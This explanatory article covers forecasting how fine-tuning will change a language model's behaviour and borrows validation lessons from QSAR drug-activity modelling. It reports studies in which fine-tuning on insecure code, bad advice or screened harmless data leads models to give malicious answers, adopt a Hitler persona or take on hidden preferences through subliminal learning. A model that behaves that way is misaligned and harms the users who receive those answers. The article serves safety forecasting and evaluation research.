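# Predicting how fine-tuning will change a language model's behavior before running it

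## What it means to forecast a fine-tuning run

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing machine-learning model on a smaller, chosen set of data or rewards. Developers use it to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant, or to give an assistant a specialty. It can also change the model in unintended ways, which developers usually discover by testing the finished model. Forecasting a fine-tuning run means estimating the change beforehand, using the training data and measurements of the starting model that take little compute. The starting model is the model just before the run, which may have only been pre-trained on web text or may already have been fine-tuned several times.

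### What fine-tuning does to the weights

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. The computation depends on billions of adjustable numbers, the weights. Training adjusts them in small steps. For each batch of examples a program computes a loss, which is high when the model does badly, and the gradient of that loss, which gives the direction in which each weight would have to move to change it. The program then moves all the weights θ a little way downhill:

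θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the step size. Fine-tuning repeats the loop that produced the model, with less data and often with a different loss. The three kinds of fine-tuning that matter here differ in their loss.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the data are prompts paired with example responses. The loss is the negative log-probability of each response token, so the model learns to reproduce the examples.

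Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred to the other. The common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss for a prompt x with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻ is

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ the starting model, σ the logistic function and β a constant. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the baseline. Because the loss depends only on this relative change, training has little direct effect on a trait that both responses share.

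Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example responses. The model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a second model that imitates human preferences, or a program that checks whether, for example, a mathematical answer is correct. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives the usual objective as the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence between the current model and the starting one, which penalizes the model for drifting too far. RL is harder to forecast because the text that will shape the model does not exist until the run is under way. Each answer also carries very little information. Thinking Machines Lab estimates roughly one bit per attempt in *LoRA Without Regret*, whereas the amount in supervised training grows with the number of tokens.

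Real recipes use these methods in sequence. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe that Lambert describes, used about a million supervised examples, then about a million preference pairs, then RL on roughly ten thousand prompts.

Fine-tuning may barely change the weights. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RL on all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model changed its main matrices by about 0.1% in relative terms. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that RL changed as little as 5% of the parameters in some cases, but that share depends on how large a change must be to count. No distinct subnetwork remains at the strict cutoff used in *What Broke & Why*.

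Many experiments leave the original weights unchanged. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it, giving W′ = W + (α/r)BA, where B and A are thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension (the rank) and α is a scaling constant. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized supervised datasets, and in RL even at rank 1. But Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure, so models that perform equally well on the task may still have different side effects.

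### Capabilities and dispositions

A capability is something a model can do when a prompt calls for it, such as solving an equation. A disposition is what the model tends to do when it could do otherwise, such as flattering the user, refusing a request, or deceiving. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) give an example in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They asked two versions of one model to complete a sentence about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The version fine-tuned on secure code had the speaker end the friendship, while the version fine-tuned on insecure code had the speaker track the person down with a gun. Both versions had the vocabulary and grammar to write either ending, and training had changed which one they wrote.

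There is some evidence that fine-tuning mostly works on this second level. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Affect Your Model?*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) analyzed small models trained on artificial tasks and found that fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying capabilities. It usually added a thin "wrapper" over them, and a few more gradient steps could restore a suppressed capability. Those models were tiny, and RL has since become a standard way to raise scores in mathematics, so the finding does not mean that fine-tuning leaves capabilities unchanged. But if a run largely selects among tendencies already in the starting model, measurements of that model may help predict the outcome.

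### Why reading the data is not enough

The obvious way to forecast a fine-tuning run is to read its training data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then sometimes gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to code. Broad bad behavior after fine-tuning on narrowly flawed data is called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein, who reproduced the effect, report that the original rates were 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked for their interesting results and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

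*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, reports the same result with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, so the effect is not specific to code. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers also produced the effect. Because a reward conveys so little information, the OpenAI team took this as a hint that training draws on something already present in the model. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the open model OLMo 3 7B gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before training on wrong advice, and misaligned answers more than 40% of the time afterwards.

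A careful reader would notice that these datasets are bad, but it is harder to predict whether training on them will make a model misbehave outside the training task. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the original team saw no such effect from secure code, or from insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The effect also depends on the model. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on the insecure code, and only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both repeats of the experiment. Reckless medical advice, which is much closer in content to the test questions, misaligned all 12 models they tried.

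Training examples that are individually harmless can also cause harm in combination. Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, told Qureshi (2026) that his team trained a model on 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favorite composer, none of which mentioned Hitler. After training, the model gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views.

Subliminal learning is harder still to forecast, because reading the training data doesn't reveal the trait it will teach. A teacher model is told to love a particular animal and then generates sequences of numbers. A filter removes everything except the numbers. A student model with the same starting point trains on them and picks up the preference. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, used this method to raise the rate at which a small Qwen model (an open family from Alibaba)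 named the wolf as its favorite animal from 8.9% to 50.4%. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, trained another Qwen model on 8,747 harmless-looking examples that people and language models had screened for any link to Ronald Reagan. The share of answers naming Reagan as favorite leader rose from 9.4% to 98.4%. Neither a keyword search of the data nor GPT-4o, when asked to judge the data, predicted this shift.

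Evans told Qureshi that the transfer is strongest when teacher and student descend from the same base model. A theorem about a single training step, covered in the section on theory, gives a reason for this pattern. It is not yet known how common the effect is in practice. In the open models that Nief and colleagues tested, it rose and then fell with LoRA rank and vanished under full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. When the training prompt was removed, the wolf rate at the same rank was 12.9%. Still, it is probably too strong to call the effect an artifact in general. The original experiments found it most reliably in OpenAI's models, which Nief and colleagues could not examine, and *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes OpenAI's fine-tuning service as training the full weights.

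### The task, stated formally

Write M for the starting model, D for the dataset, R for the training recipe (the loss, learning rate, number of steps, LoRA rank and so on) and F for the behavior together with the test that measures it. In RL, D stands for the prompts and the grader. The run turns M into a new model M′ = Train(M, D, R), and the behavior shift is

Δ = F(M′) − F(M)

The task is to estimate Δ, or else the probability P(Δ > τ) that it exceeds some threshold τ, without completing the run.

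The threshold τ should be larger than the change in scores that harmless training causes. Schreiber and Goldstein saw some loss of alignment even after training on secure code, and they count only the difference between the insecure and secure runs as emergent misalignment.

Published versions of the task tend to leave out the training settings, R. Wang, Xu and colleagues define an estimator that takes a dataset and a model, while *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses triples of model, dataset and failure mode. Leaving out R is reasonable when every run uses similar settings, but risky otherwise. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 0.03 times the default, misalignment fell by 76.5% and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task. A forecast based only on M and D would be the same for both learning rates, so it would be wrong about at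 least one of the runs.

The choice of F can matter as much. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful chat. On the usual test questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When the system prompt told the model to put its answers into a code template, 22.3% were. A forecast of "no change" would have been right on the first test and badly wrong on the second, even though the model and the questions were the same.

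Chance limits how accurate a forecast can be. Three more of Schreiber and Goldstein's open models became significantly misaligned under one random seed but not the other. The same M, D and R can therefore produce different shifts, and no forecaster can predict the part that depends on the seed.

### What the inputs cost

Reading D requires no access to M and almost no compute. The other inputs a forecaster might use, roughly in order of increasing compute, are a forward pass through the starting model, gradients, a short trial run, a smaller model trained in full, and the full run itself. An internal measurement is a number that comes from the starting model's activations, gradients or output probabilities, without a completed run.

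A forward pass feeds text through the model once and produces the output probabilities and the activations, which are the vectors the model computes at each layer. Computing gradients also requires a backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, so the two passes together take about three times as much as a forward pass alone. Half of the backward work carries the error signal through the layers, and half computes the change for each weight. LoRA skips most of the second half, which is why Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* puts its compute at about 67% of full fine-tuning's.

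Computing gradients for a whole dataset takes as much computation as one pass of full training over it. A forecast from gradients therefore saves computation only if it uses a sample of the data or replaces several passes. The order can also change further up the list, because three passes of training on a model a tenth the size take less arithmetic than a single gradient pass through the large one.

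Wang, Xu and colleagues timed their forecast, which uses only forward passes, on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. It took 449 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 2,519 seconds for the LoRA run it was meant to replace. The saving is small for one run of this size, but it matters when a developer has hundreds of candidate datasets, a model many times larger, or an RL run that takes weeks. Forecasting is also safer, because developers can learn that a run would produce a misaligned model without creating one.

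Spending more compute on a forecast does not always make it more accurate. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout a 40-step run. In all seven combinations of model and seed that ended up misaligned on the code data, the misalignment was still undetectable at step 8, so an 8-step trial run would have missed it every time. Testing a smaller model would also have been misleading, because the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 showed almost no effect from the data that misaligned the 235-billion-parameter version.

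### How to score a forecast

The simplest measure of how well forecasts predict the size of a shift is the correlation r between predicted and actual values, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. R-squared (R²) is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for. It equals one minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared deviations of the outcomes from their mean. When the predictions come from a straight line fitted to the same data, R² equals r². Schreiber and Goldstein found r = 0.67 between model size and severity of misalignment across 13 models, which gives R² = 0.45 and leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

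Correlation and R² can disagree on new cases. Suppose three runs shift a behavior by 10, 20 and 30 points, and a forecaster predicted 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is 1, but R² is about −4.7, far worse than guessing the average of 20 for every run. A developer could use such forecasts to rank datasets, but not to judge whether a shift will be large.

It also matters what varies from case to case. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used activations from before fine-tuning to predict alignment scores afterwards, with an R² between 20% and 50%. Their cases were test questions within a run, so the result helps predict which questions a misaligned model will answer badly, but it does not show which of two datasets would misalign a model.

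Accuracy can be misleading for yes-or-no forecasts. Suppose 22 of 100 runs show a harmful shift, about the proportion in Chen and colleagues' test set. A forecaster that always answers "no" is right 78% of the time but is worthless, since it misses every harmful run. Another forecaster answers "yes" for 40 runs, of which 18 turn out harmful, and "no" for the other 60, of which 4 do. It catches most of the harmful runs but has a lower accuracy, 74%.

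| Forecaster | Harmful runs caught | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" (0%) | 0 of 22 | 78% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.220 |
| Always "22%" | 0 of 22 | 78% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.172 |
| Flags 40 runs (45% if flagged, 7% if not) | 18 of 22 | 74% | 77% | 0.77 | 0.136 |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of harmful runs caught and the share of harmless runs cleared, here 82% and 72%. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful run gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving every probability would not change it.

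The Brier score does take the probabilities themselves into account. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the harmful shift occurred and 0 if it did not, and lower is better. The score depends partly on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If forecasts are calibrated, about 30% of the runs given a forecast of 30% should turn out harmful. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. At a base rate of 22%, a forecaster who says "22%" every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one run from another. That constant forecast earns a Brier score of 0.172, which is the score to beat and is harder to beat than the 0.25 earned by a constant forecast of 50%.

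## The record of predicting drug activity from molecular measurements

A method that predicts the effects of fine-tuning well on one set of runs may do badly on the next. Drug chemists have long faced the same problem. Because making and testing a new molecule is slow and expensive, they have tried since the 1960s to predict a molecule's effect from measurements of its structure. A statistical model that does this is called a quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR) model. Many QSAR models passed their builders' own tests but failed on new molecules, and chemists have learned a good deal about why.

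### Building a QSAR model

To build a model that predicts drug activity, chemists start with molecules whose effects are already known from laboratory measurements. A common measure is the concentration C needed to produce a fixed effect, such as halving an enzyme's activity. More potent molecules work at lower concentrations, so chemists usually model log(1/C), which rises by 1 each time C falls tenfold. They then describe each molecule with a set of numbers, called descriptors, and fit a formula that relates these to the molecule's activity.

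Corwin Hansch and Toshio Fujita introduced the method in 1964. A typical Hansch equation is

log(1/C) = −a(log P)² + b log P + ρσ + c

Here log P measures how much more readily the molecule dissolves in an oily solvent than in water, σ measures how strongly a side group attracts electrons, and the fit determines a, b, ρ and c. A drug must both travel through watery fluids and cross fatty membranes, so the squared term allows activity to peak at a middle value of log P. According to Kubinyi's *Validation and Predictivity of QSAR Models* (2004), early researchers used only a few such descriptors and wanted mainly to explain known activities, and prediction became the main goal later.

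One of Kubinyi's examples has a single descriptor. It concerns 31 steroids and how tightly each binds to a protein that carries steroid hormones in the blood. The descriptor x is 1 if the molecule has a double bond between carbon atoms 4 and 5 of its rings, and 0 if it does not. On a logarithmic scale, the fitted formula is

affinity = 5.186 + 1.861x

Because x takes only two values, the least-squares line passes through the average of each group, so it predicts a log affinity of 5.186 for steroids without the double bond and 7.047 for those with it. The difference of 1.861 means that steroids with the double bond bind about 73 times as tightly (10^1.861 ≈ 73). The correlation is 0.838, so the presence or absence of the double bond accounts for about 70% of the variation in affinity. The typical error is 0.6 log units, or a factor of four.

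Modern QSAR models use far more descriptors. A popular choice is the extended-connectivity fingerprint, or Morgan fingerprint. To compute it, software lists every small fragment around each atom, sorts the fragments into one or two thousand groups, and records which groups are present. A machine-learning method replaces the Hansch equation. It may be a random forest, which averages the predictions of several hundred decision trees, or a neural network that takes the molecule as input in the form of a graph of atoms and bonds.

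The parts of a QSAR study correspond roughly to those of a fine-tuning forecast:

| Drug chemistry | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Molecule | Starting model, dataset and training recipe together |
| Descriptor | Internal measurement, or a feature of the data |
| Laboratory test | The full training run and the behavioral test after it |
| Activity | Behavior shift |
| Series of related molecules | Runs that share a starting model or a type of data |

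The analogy with predicting drug activity suggests which mistakes to look for in fine-tuning research, but not how often they occur. Engineers face many of the same problems when they fit surrogate models, which are fast formulas that approximate slow simulations.

### Good scores that did not carry over

QSAR builders often had only about 30 molecules, so they were reluctant to set any aside for testing. Many relied on leave-one-out cross-validation instead. The builder removes one molecule, fits the formula to the others, predicts the missing one, and repeats this for every molecule. The result is

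q² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is the measured activity of molecule i, ŷᵢ the prediction from the formula fitted without it, and ȳ the average activity. For the steroid formula q² is 0.667, only slightly below the R² of 0.70. The two are close because removing one steroid barely moves the average of its group. In a group of ten, each error grows by a factor of only 10/9.

Chemists often took a q² above 0.5 as proof that a model could predict. In *Beware of q2!*, Golbraikh and Tropsha (2002) tested this on several datasets, using a method that predicts each molecule's activity from its nearest neighbors. q² did not correlate with accuracy on separate test molecules in any of the datasets. They concluded that a high q² is necessary but not sufficient, and that only external validation can establish that a model is reliable. External validation means testing a predictor on cases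 that were not used to build or select it.

Kubinyi's experiments show how large the gap can be. They used a well-known dataset of 31 compounds tested against parasitic worms, with 53 descriptors for each compound. Choosing up to four descriptors gives 317,682 possible formulas. Kubinyi set aside ten compounds at random, searched all the formulas for the one that best fitted the other 21, and repeated this 1,000 times. About 75% of the best-fitting formulas had a q² above 0.6, but only 1.6% predicted the ten held-out compounds with an R² above 0.6. (A second count in the same paper implies at least 5.6%.) More than half of the formulas did worse on the held-out compounds than guessing the average activity.

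The main reason is that the search used all 21 compounds before cross-validation began. In later lecture slides, Kubinyi explained that the search selects some descriptors because they happen to match the errors in the data. Unless the builder repeats the selection in every round of cross-validation, those descriptors stay in the formula and worsen its predictions for new compounds. The remedy is to leave out a molecule and then redo the entire search without it.

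An external test can also mislead when it is small. Kubinyi split the steroids in two ways, each time with 21 for fitting and ten for testing. One split gave a q² of 0.726 and a test R² of 0.477, while the other gave a q² of 0.454 and a test R² of 0.909. Much of the difference depended on whether one unusual steroid fell into the fitting set or the test set. The second split also suggests that Golbraikh and Tropsha go too far in calling a high q² "necessary", because a model with a poor q² predicted its test set very well. A study with a few dozen fine-tuning runs should therefore report results for many splits, or at least report how much its result depends on the split used.

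### Chance correlation and label scrambling

Anyone who tries enough descriptors will find one that fits the data by chance. In *Chance factors in studies of quantitative structure-activity relationships*, Topliss and Edwards (1979) ran simulated QSAR studies on random numbers and, under some conditions, often obtained a high R². They stressed that the risk of a chance correlation depends on how many descriptors a researcher screens, not only on how many appear in the final formula. Some published correlations were less significant than first believed.

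Strong correlations arise by chance more often in small samples. Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation of 0.67 between model size and misalignment came from 13 models. In a sample that small, a useless measurement chosen in advance would correlate that strongly with the outcome only about 1% of the time. But a researcher who screened 53 independent useless measurements would have nearly an even chance of finding at least one that did. A language model has far more than 53 candidate measurements, since a researcher can vary the layer, the token position, the trait and the way of averaging.

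Label scrambling, which chemists also call y-randomization, measures this risk directly. The researcher shuffles the activities among the molecules many times, breaking any link between structure and activity, and repeats the whole model-building procedure after each shuffle. The resulting scores show how well the procedure does by chance, and the model built on the real data should score clearly higher.

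The search for descriptors must be part of what the researcher repeats. Kubinyi tested this on the worm compounds with the F statistic, which rewards a good fit and penalizes extra descriptors:

F = R²(n − k − 1) / [k(1 − R²)]

Here n is the number of compounds and k the number of descriptors in the formula. The best formula for the real data had F = 23.27. When Kubinyi shuffled the activities but kept the same descriptors, 95% of the fits had F below 6.6. When Kubinyi searched again for the best descriptors after each shuffle, as the test requires, the 95% limit rose to 12.3. Many formulas that fit well only because of the search would therefore pass the easier version of the test.

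A related check replaces the descriptors with random numbers. *y-Randomization and its variants in QSPR/QSAR* (2007) reports that this check is usually harder to pass, because real descriptors are correlated with one another and so give fewer independent chances of a lucky fit. Some equations published shortly before the paper failed the tests. In Kubinyi's experiments, the best random-number formulas fit steadily better as the number of columns grew. With 60 columns, the best formula reached an F of 16.3 or more in 5% of runs, which for a four-descriptor formula means an R² of about 0.71.

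The real worm formula passed all of these tests, but the same search rarely produced formulas that could predict held-out compounds. Scrambling can show that a dataset contains some real relationship, but the search may still have picked the wrong formula for it.

### Similar molecules with very different effects

QSAR depends on the idea that similar molecules have similar effects. In a 2006 editorial, Gerald Maggiora argued that QSAR often disappoints because this is not always true. He compared the landscape of activity to Bryce Canyon in Utah, which is full of sudden drops. An activity cliff is a pair of molecules with nearly the same structure but very different potency, often defined as at least a hundredfold difference.

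*Exploring QSAR models for activity-cliff prediction* (2023) gives an example in which adding one hydroxyl group (an oxygen atom and a hydrogen atom) to a blood-thinning molecule made it almost 1,000 times as effective at blocking its target. Such jumps are physically plausible because a tenfold change in potency takes little more than one kilocalorie per mole of binding energy, which a single hydrogen bond can supply. In the paper's tests on three protein targets, nine QSAR models missed most cliffs when neither molecule's activity was known, but caught many more when given the measured activity of one.

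More powerful methods have not solved the problem. In *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs* (2022), van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni compared 24 methods on 30 targets, and all of them predicted poorly on cliffs. Simple methods that used descriptors did better than deep learning. A software bug had affected how they split the molecules into training and test sets, but their 2023 correction reports the same conclusions after retraining. Cliffs can also be common. In the corrected data, 25% of the compounds in the androgen receptor dataset and 48% of those for a blood-clotting factor belong to one.

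Fine-tuning has at least one similar case. Training on insecure code caused misalignment, but training on the same code did not when the user in the examples had asked for it for teaching purposes. A measurement that mainly reflects the code would give nearly the same forecast for both datasets. The result for pairs of molecules where one activity is already known is more encouraging. If it carries over to fine-tuning, a developer could forecast a new run more reliably after completing a similar one.

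Johnson, a chemist at the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb, doubted that cliffs were the main problem. In *The Trouble with QSAR* (2007), Johnson pointed out that cliffs should spoil only a few predictions in each series, but in practice most predictions were poor. Johnson thought a better explanation was that a large pool of descriptors yields many formulas with nearly equal scores. Each formula is a different hypothesis about what makes a molecule active, and most are wrong. Builders then keep the best-scoring formula and treat a correlation as a cause. Some try formula after formula until one predicts the test molecules, which makes the test set part of the training data.

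Johnson recommended designed experiments. If a formula implies that a feature raises activity, chemists should make a molecule that differs in that feature and measure its activity. The equivalent in fine-tuning is to change the feature of the data that the forecast is based on, train again, and check whether the behavior shift changes as predicted.

### Choosing the test molecules

Even an external test can be too easy if its molecules closely resemble those in the training set. The usual method is to split the molecules at random. Because chemists tend to make many variants of a promising molecule, most test molecules then have a close relative in the training set. A scaffold split puts all molecules with the same core of rings and connecting chains in the same set. A time split trains the model on molecules that chemists tested earlier and predicts those they tested later, which comes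 closest to how a project would use the model.

Sheridan (2013) compared ways of splitting data into training and test sets with true prospective prediction, in which the model makes its predictions before anyone measures the molecules. Random splits gave an R² that was too high, splits that held out whole classes of molecules gave one that was too low, and time splits came closest to the R² of prospective prediction.

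*SIMPD* (2023) repeats this comparison on 138 projects at the drug company Novartis. A random forest usually scored higher on random splits than on time splits. Splits that held out the molecules with the fewest close neighbors often gave lower scores than time splits, but in some projects they gave higher ones. One reason may be that molecules become larger, more polar and harder to make as a project proceeds, a trend that distance from the training set does not fully capture.

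Language models also change over time, as developers alter their pre-training data, size and post-training. A developer who wants to forecast runs on next year's model needs to know how well a predictor built on older models works on newer ones. A random split of fine-tuning runs would usually not measure this, because it would put the same starting models and datasets in both the training and test sets.

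Wallach and Heifets, of the drug-discovery company Atomwise, looked for the same weakness in public benchmarks. Wallach and Heifets (2017), in *Most Ligand-Based Classification Benchmarks Reward Memorization Rather than Generalization*, proposed a measure of how easily a program could pass a test by copying the label of the most similar training molecule. Let H(V, T) measure how close the molecules in group V are to their nearest neighbors in group T, with higher values meaning closer. If the subscripts a and i stand for active and inactive molecules, V for the test set and T for the training set, the bias is

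B = [H(Vₐ, Tₐ) − H(Vₐ, Tᵢ)] + [H(Vᵢ, Tᵢ) − H(Vᵢ, Tₐ)]

B is large when active test molecules lie closer to active training molecules than to inactive ones, and inactive test molecules lie closer to inactive training molecules than to active ones. Only relative closeness matters, because copying the nearest training molecule's label can give the right prediction even for a test molecule quite unlike everything in the training set.

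Across the benchmarks they examined, Wallach and Heifets found that B strongly predicted how well standard methods scored. One benchmark covered 560 protein targets and already kept clusters of similar molecules together. A random forest reached an average AUROC of 0.85 on it, and copying the nearest neighbor reached 0.76. Differences in B accounted for 71% of the variation in the random forest's scores between targets. Given little more than a count of each molecule's atoms by type, the random forest still reached 0.78.

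This correlation does not by itself prove that the models memorize, because a real link between structure and activity would also place active molecules near one another. Wallach and Heifets got stronger evidence from an experiment with test molecules from the drug company Merck. For each target, they trained models on molecules active against an unrelated protein instead of molecules known to be active against the target. Such a model should do no better than chance, yet the random forest averaged an AUROC of 0.59 and scored above 0.9 on the most biased target pairs. The active test molecules came from Merck's own files and the inactive ones from a public database, so the models may have partly learned to recognize where a molecule came from.

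Later benchmark builders used this bias measure to design better tests, but it did not detect every problem. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) reports both faults in a widely used benchmark whose makers had applied the measure. In fine-tuning, the corresponding control is a predictor that finds the most similar earlier run and copies its result. A forecast from internal measurements should be more accurate than this control.

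### Stating where a predictor applies

Regulators who accept QSAR predictions in place of some laboratory tests needed common standards. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) set out five principles, which *Study of the Applicability Domain of the QSAR Classification Models* lists. They translate to fine-tuning as follows:

1. The model has a defined endpoint. For fine-tuning, this means naming the behavior and the test that measures it.
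2. Its algorithm is unambiguous, so that another team would compute the same forecast from the same inputs.
3. It has a defined applicability domain, the range of cases on which it has earned trust. A forecast might cover only LoRA runs on models of a certain size.
4. Its builders report suitable measures of fit, robustness and predictive accuracy. These are three separate things, and Kubinyi's formulas did well on the first two but not on the third.
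5. It has a mechanistic interpretation, if possible. A forecast is more credible if someone can explain why the measurement should affect what the model learns.

Models often don't meet the third principle. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models*, which covers models of thyroid disruption, found that about 37% of them did not define their domain.

Chemists don't agree on a single way to compute an applicability domain, but a common method uses Tanimoto similarity. This is the number of fragments two molecules share divided by the number found in either. If one molecule has 40 fragments, another has 50 and they share 30, the similarity is 30/(40 + 50 − 30) = 0.5. For each new molecule, a program finds the highest similarity to any molecule in the training set. *Graph Neural Networks vs. Traditional QSAR*, a study of how molecules smell, treats a molecule as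 outside the domain if this highest similarity is below 0.5.

A good threshold depends on how fast errors grow with distance from the training set. *Applicability domains are common in QSAR but irrelevant for conventional ML tasks*, a blog post from the drug-discovery company Variational AI, plots errors against Tanimoto distance (one minus the similarity) for 37 targets. For molecules close to the training set, predicted potency was typically off by a factor of about three, roughly as much as repeated laboratory measurements differ. The errors grew steadily with distance, regardless of the algorithm.

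Another common method is leverage, which measures how unusual a molecule's descriptors are. *Explainable Multi-Isoform QSAR, PubChem Concordance, and Applicability-Domain-Guided Prioritization* gives the formula h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, where x holds the new molecule's descriptors and X holds those of the training set. A molecule counts as outside the domain when h exceeds 3(p + 1)/n, for p descriptors and n training molecules. This method misses any difference between molecules that the descriptors leave out. For the steroid formula, the limit is 3 × 2/31 ≈ 0.19, and the leverage of a molecule without the double bond is one divided by the number of training steroids without it. If there are at least six of those, aspirin would count as inside the domain, although it is not a steroid. Similarly, a forecast built on one trait direction might look safe to apply to a reinforcement learning run even if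 every earlier run had used supervised training.

### Whether stronger methods escape the limit

Variational AI argues that applicability domains are a sign of weak methods. A model that works only near its training set is of no use for most molecules a chemist could make, because they lie far from any tested one. In image recognition, by contrast, the company found no link between a network's accuracy and a picture's distance from the nearest training picture. Two photographs of Persian cats are no closer to each other, pixel by pixel, than a photograph of a cat is to one of an electric fan, yet networks classify them well. The company concludes that better algorithms and more data should widen the domain for molecules too.

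The comparison with images is weaker than it looks, because pixel distance is a poor measure of how new a picture is. A new photograph of a cat shares shapes and textures with many training photographs even when few pixels match. The test photographs also come from the same collection as the training ones, so high accuracy on them shows little about how well a model would handle unfamiliar kinds of picture.

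Guo and Ding (2026) ran a more direct test in *Do Larger Models Really Win in Drug Discovery?*, comparing several kinds of model on 26 properties of molecules with more than 165,000 labels. They used random splits, scaffold splits, and splits that kept whole regions of chemical space apart. In one of their datasets, the average similarity between a test molecule and its nearest training molecule was 0.80 with the random split, 0.70 with the scaffold split, and 0.46 with the split by region. The table shows average results for the toxicity tests, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect score is 1, and the score for random guessing equals the share of toxic molecules in the data.

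| Method | Random split | Scaffold split | Separated regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical machine learning on fingerprints and descriptors | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Language models pretrained on written chemical formulas | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Graph neural networks | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Fixed rules written by large language models | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

Every trained method lost accuracy as the test molecules became less familiar, and the same happened for the other two groups of properties. The neural networks usually lost a little less than the classical methods. They also ranked first more often on the hardest split, but their main scores came from the training epoch that did best on the test molecules. When Guo and Ding averaged the last three epochs instead, the neural networks ranked first less often, so part of their advantage came from using the test set to choose the model.

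These results do not rule out Variational AI's prediction. The largest trained network had only 77 million parameters, and the much larger GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote rules for a program to apply but did not predict the molecules' properties directly. For now, though, even a bigger or more modern predictor still needs to be tested on unfamiliar cases. The written rules were the least accurate method but lost the least accuracy on the toxicity tests, probably because they draw on general chemical knowledge and depend less on similar molecules in the training set. A language model's judgment of a fine-tuning dataset might likewise lose less accuracy than a fitted formula when the run is unlike earlier ones.

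### Where the analogy is weak

Chemists have far more data than fine-tuning researchers. The Novartis projects had between 335 and 6,585 compounds each, and Variational AI counts 77,552 compounds tested against a single cancer target. Fine-tuning studies have at most hundreds of runs, often on a few starting models. Two hundred runs on four models provide only four examples of how the starting model affects the result, however many datasets the researchers used.

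Molecules and proteins also stay the same, so a measurement from 1990 is still useful. But developers replace language models within months, and a predictor fitted to one generation may need new fine-tuning runs for the next. Chemists also have a standard way to measure how similar two molecules are. A comparable measure for fine-tuning would have to combine the similarity of the models, the datasets and the training recipes, and it isn't clear how to weigh these.

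Other differences should make fine-tuning easier to predict than drug activity. A chemist's descriptors usually describe the drug but not the body it acts on. A researcher with access to the weights can measure how the starting model responds to the actual training data and can compute the first training step exactly. Designed experiments are also faster, because editing a dataset and retraining a small model takes hours, while making a new molecule can take weeks. Fine-tuning researchers may therefore need fewer cases than chemists did, if their measurements capture what causes the change.

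### Questions to ask of a forecast

1. How many runs did the researchers have, and how many different starting models and datasets did these include?
2. How many measurements, layers and settings did they try, and did they repeat the whole search on scrambled outcomes?
3. Did they test the forecast on runs that had no influence on any of their choices?
4. What was new about the test runs: the questions, the random seed, the dataset, the training method or the starting model?
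5. Does the forecast beat a constant guess, the result of the most similar earlier run, and a plain reading of the data?
6. Can it tell apart datasets or recipes that look nearly the same but lead to different behavior?
7. Did the researchers state which runs the forecast covers, and how many fell outside?
8. Did anyone change the supposed cause, train again, and find the predicted change in behavior?

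## Earlier scores for ranking networks without training them

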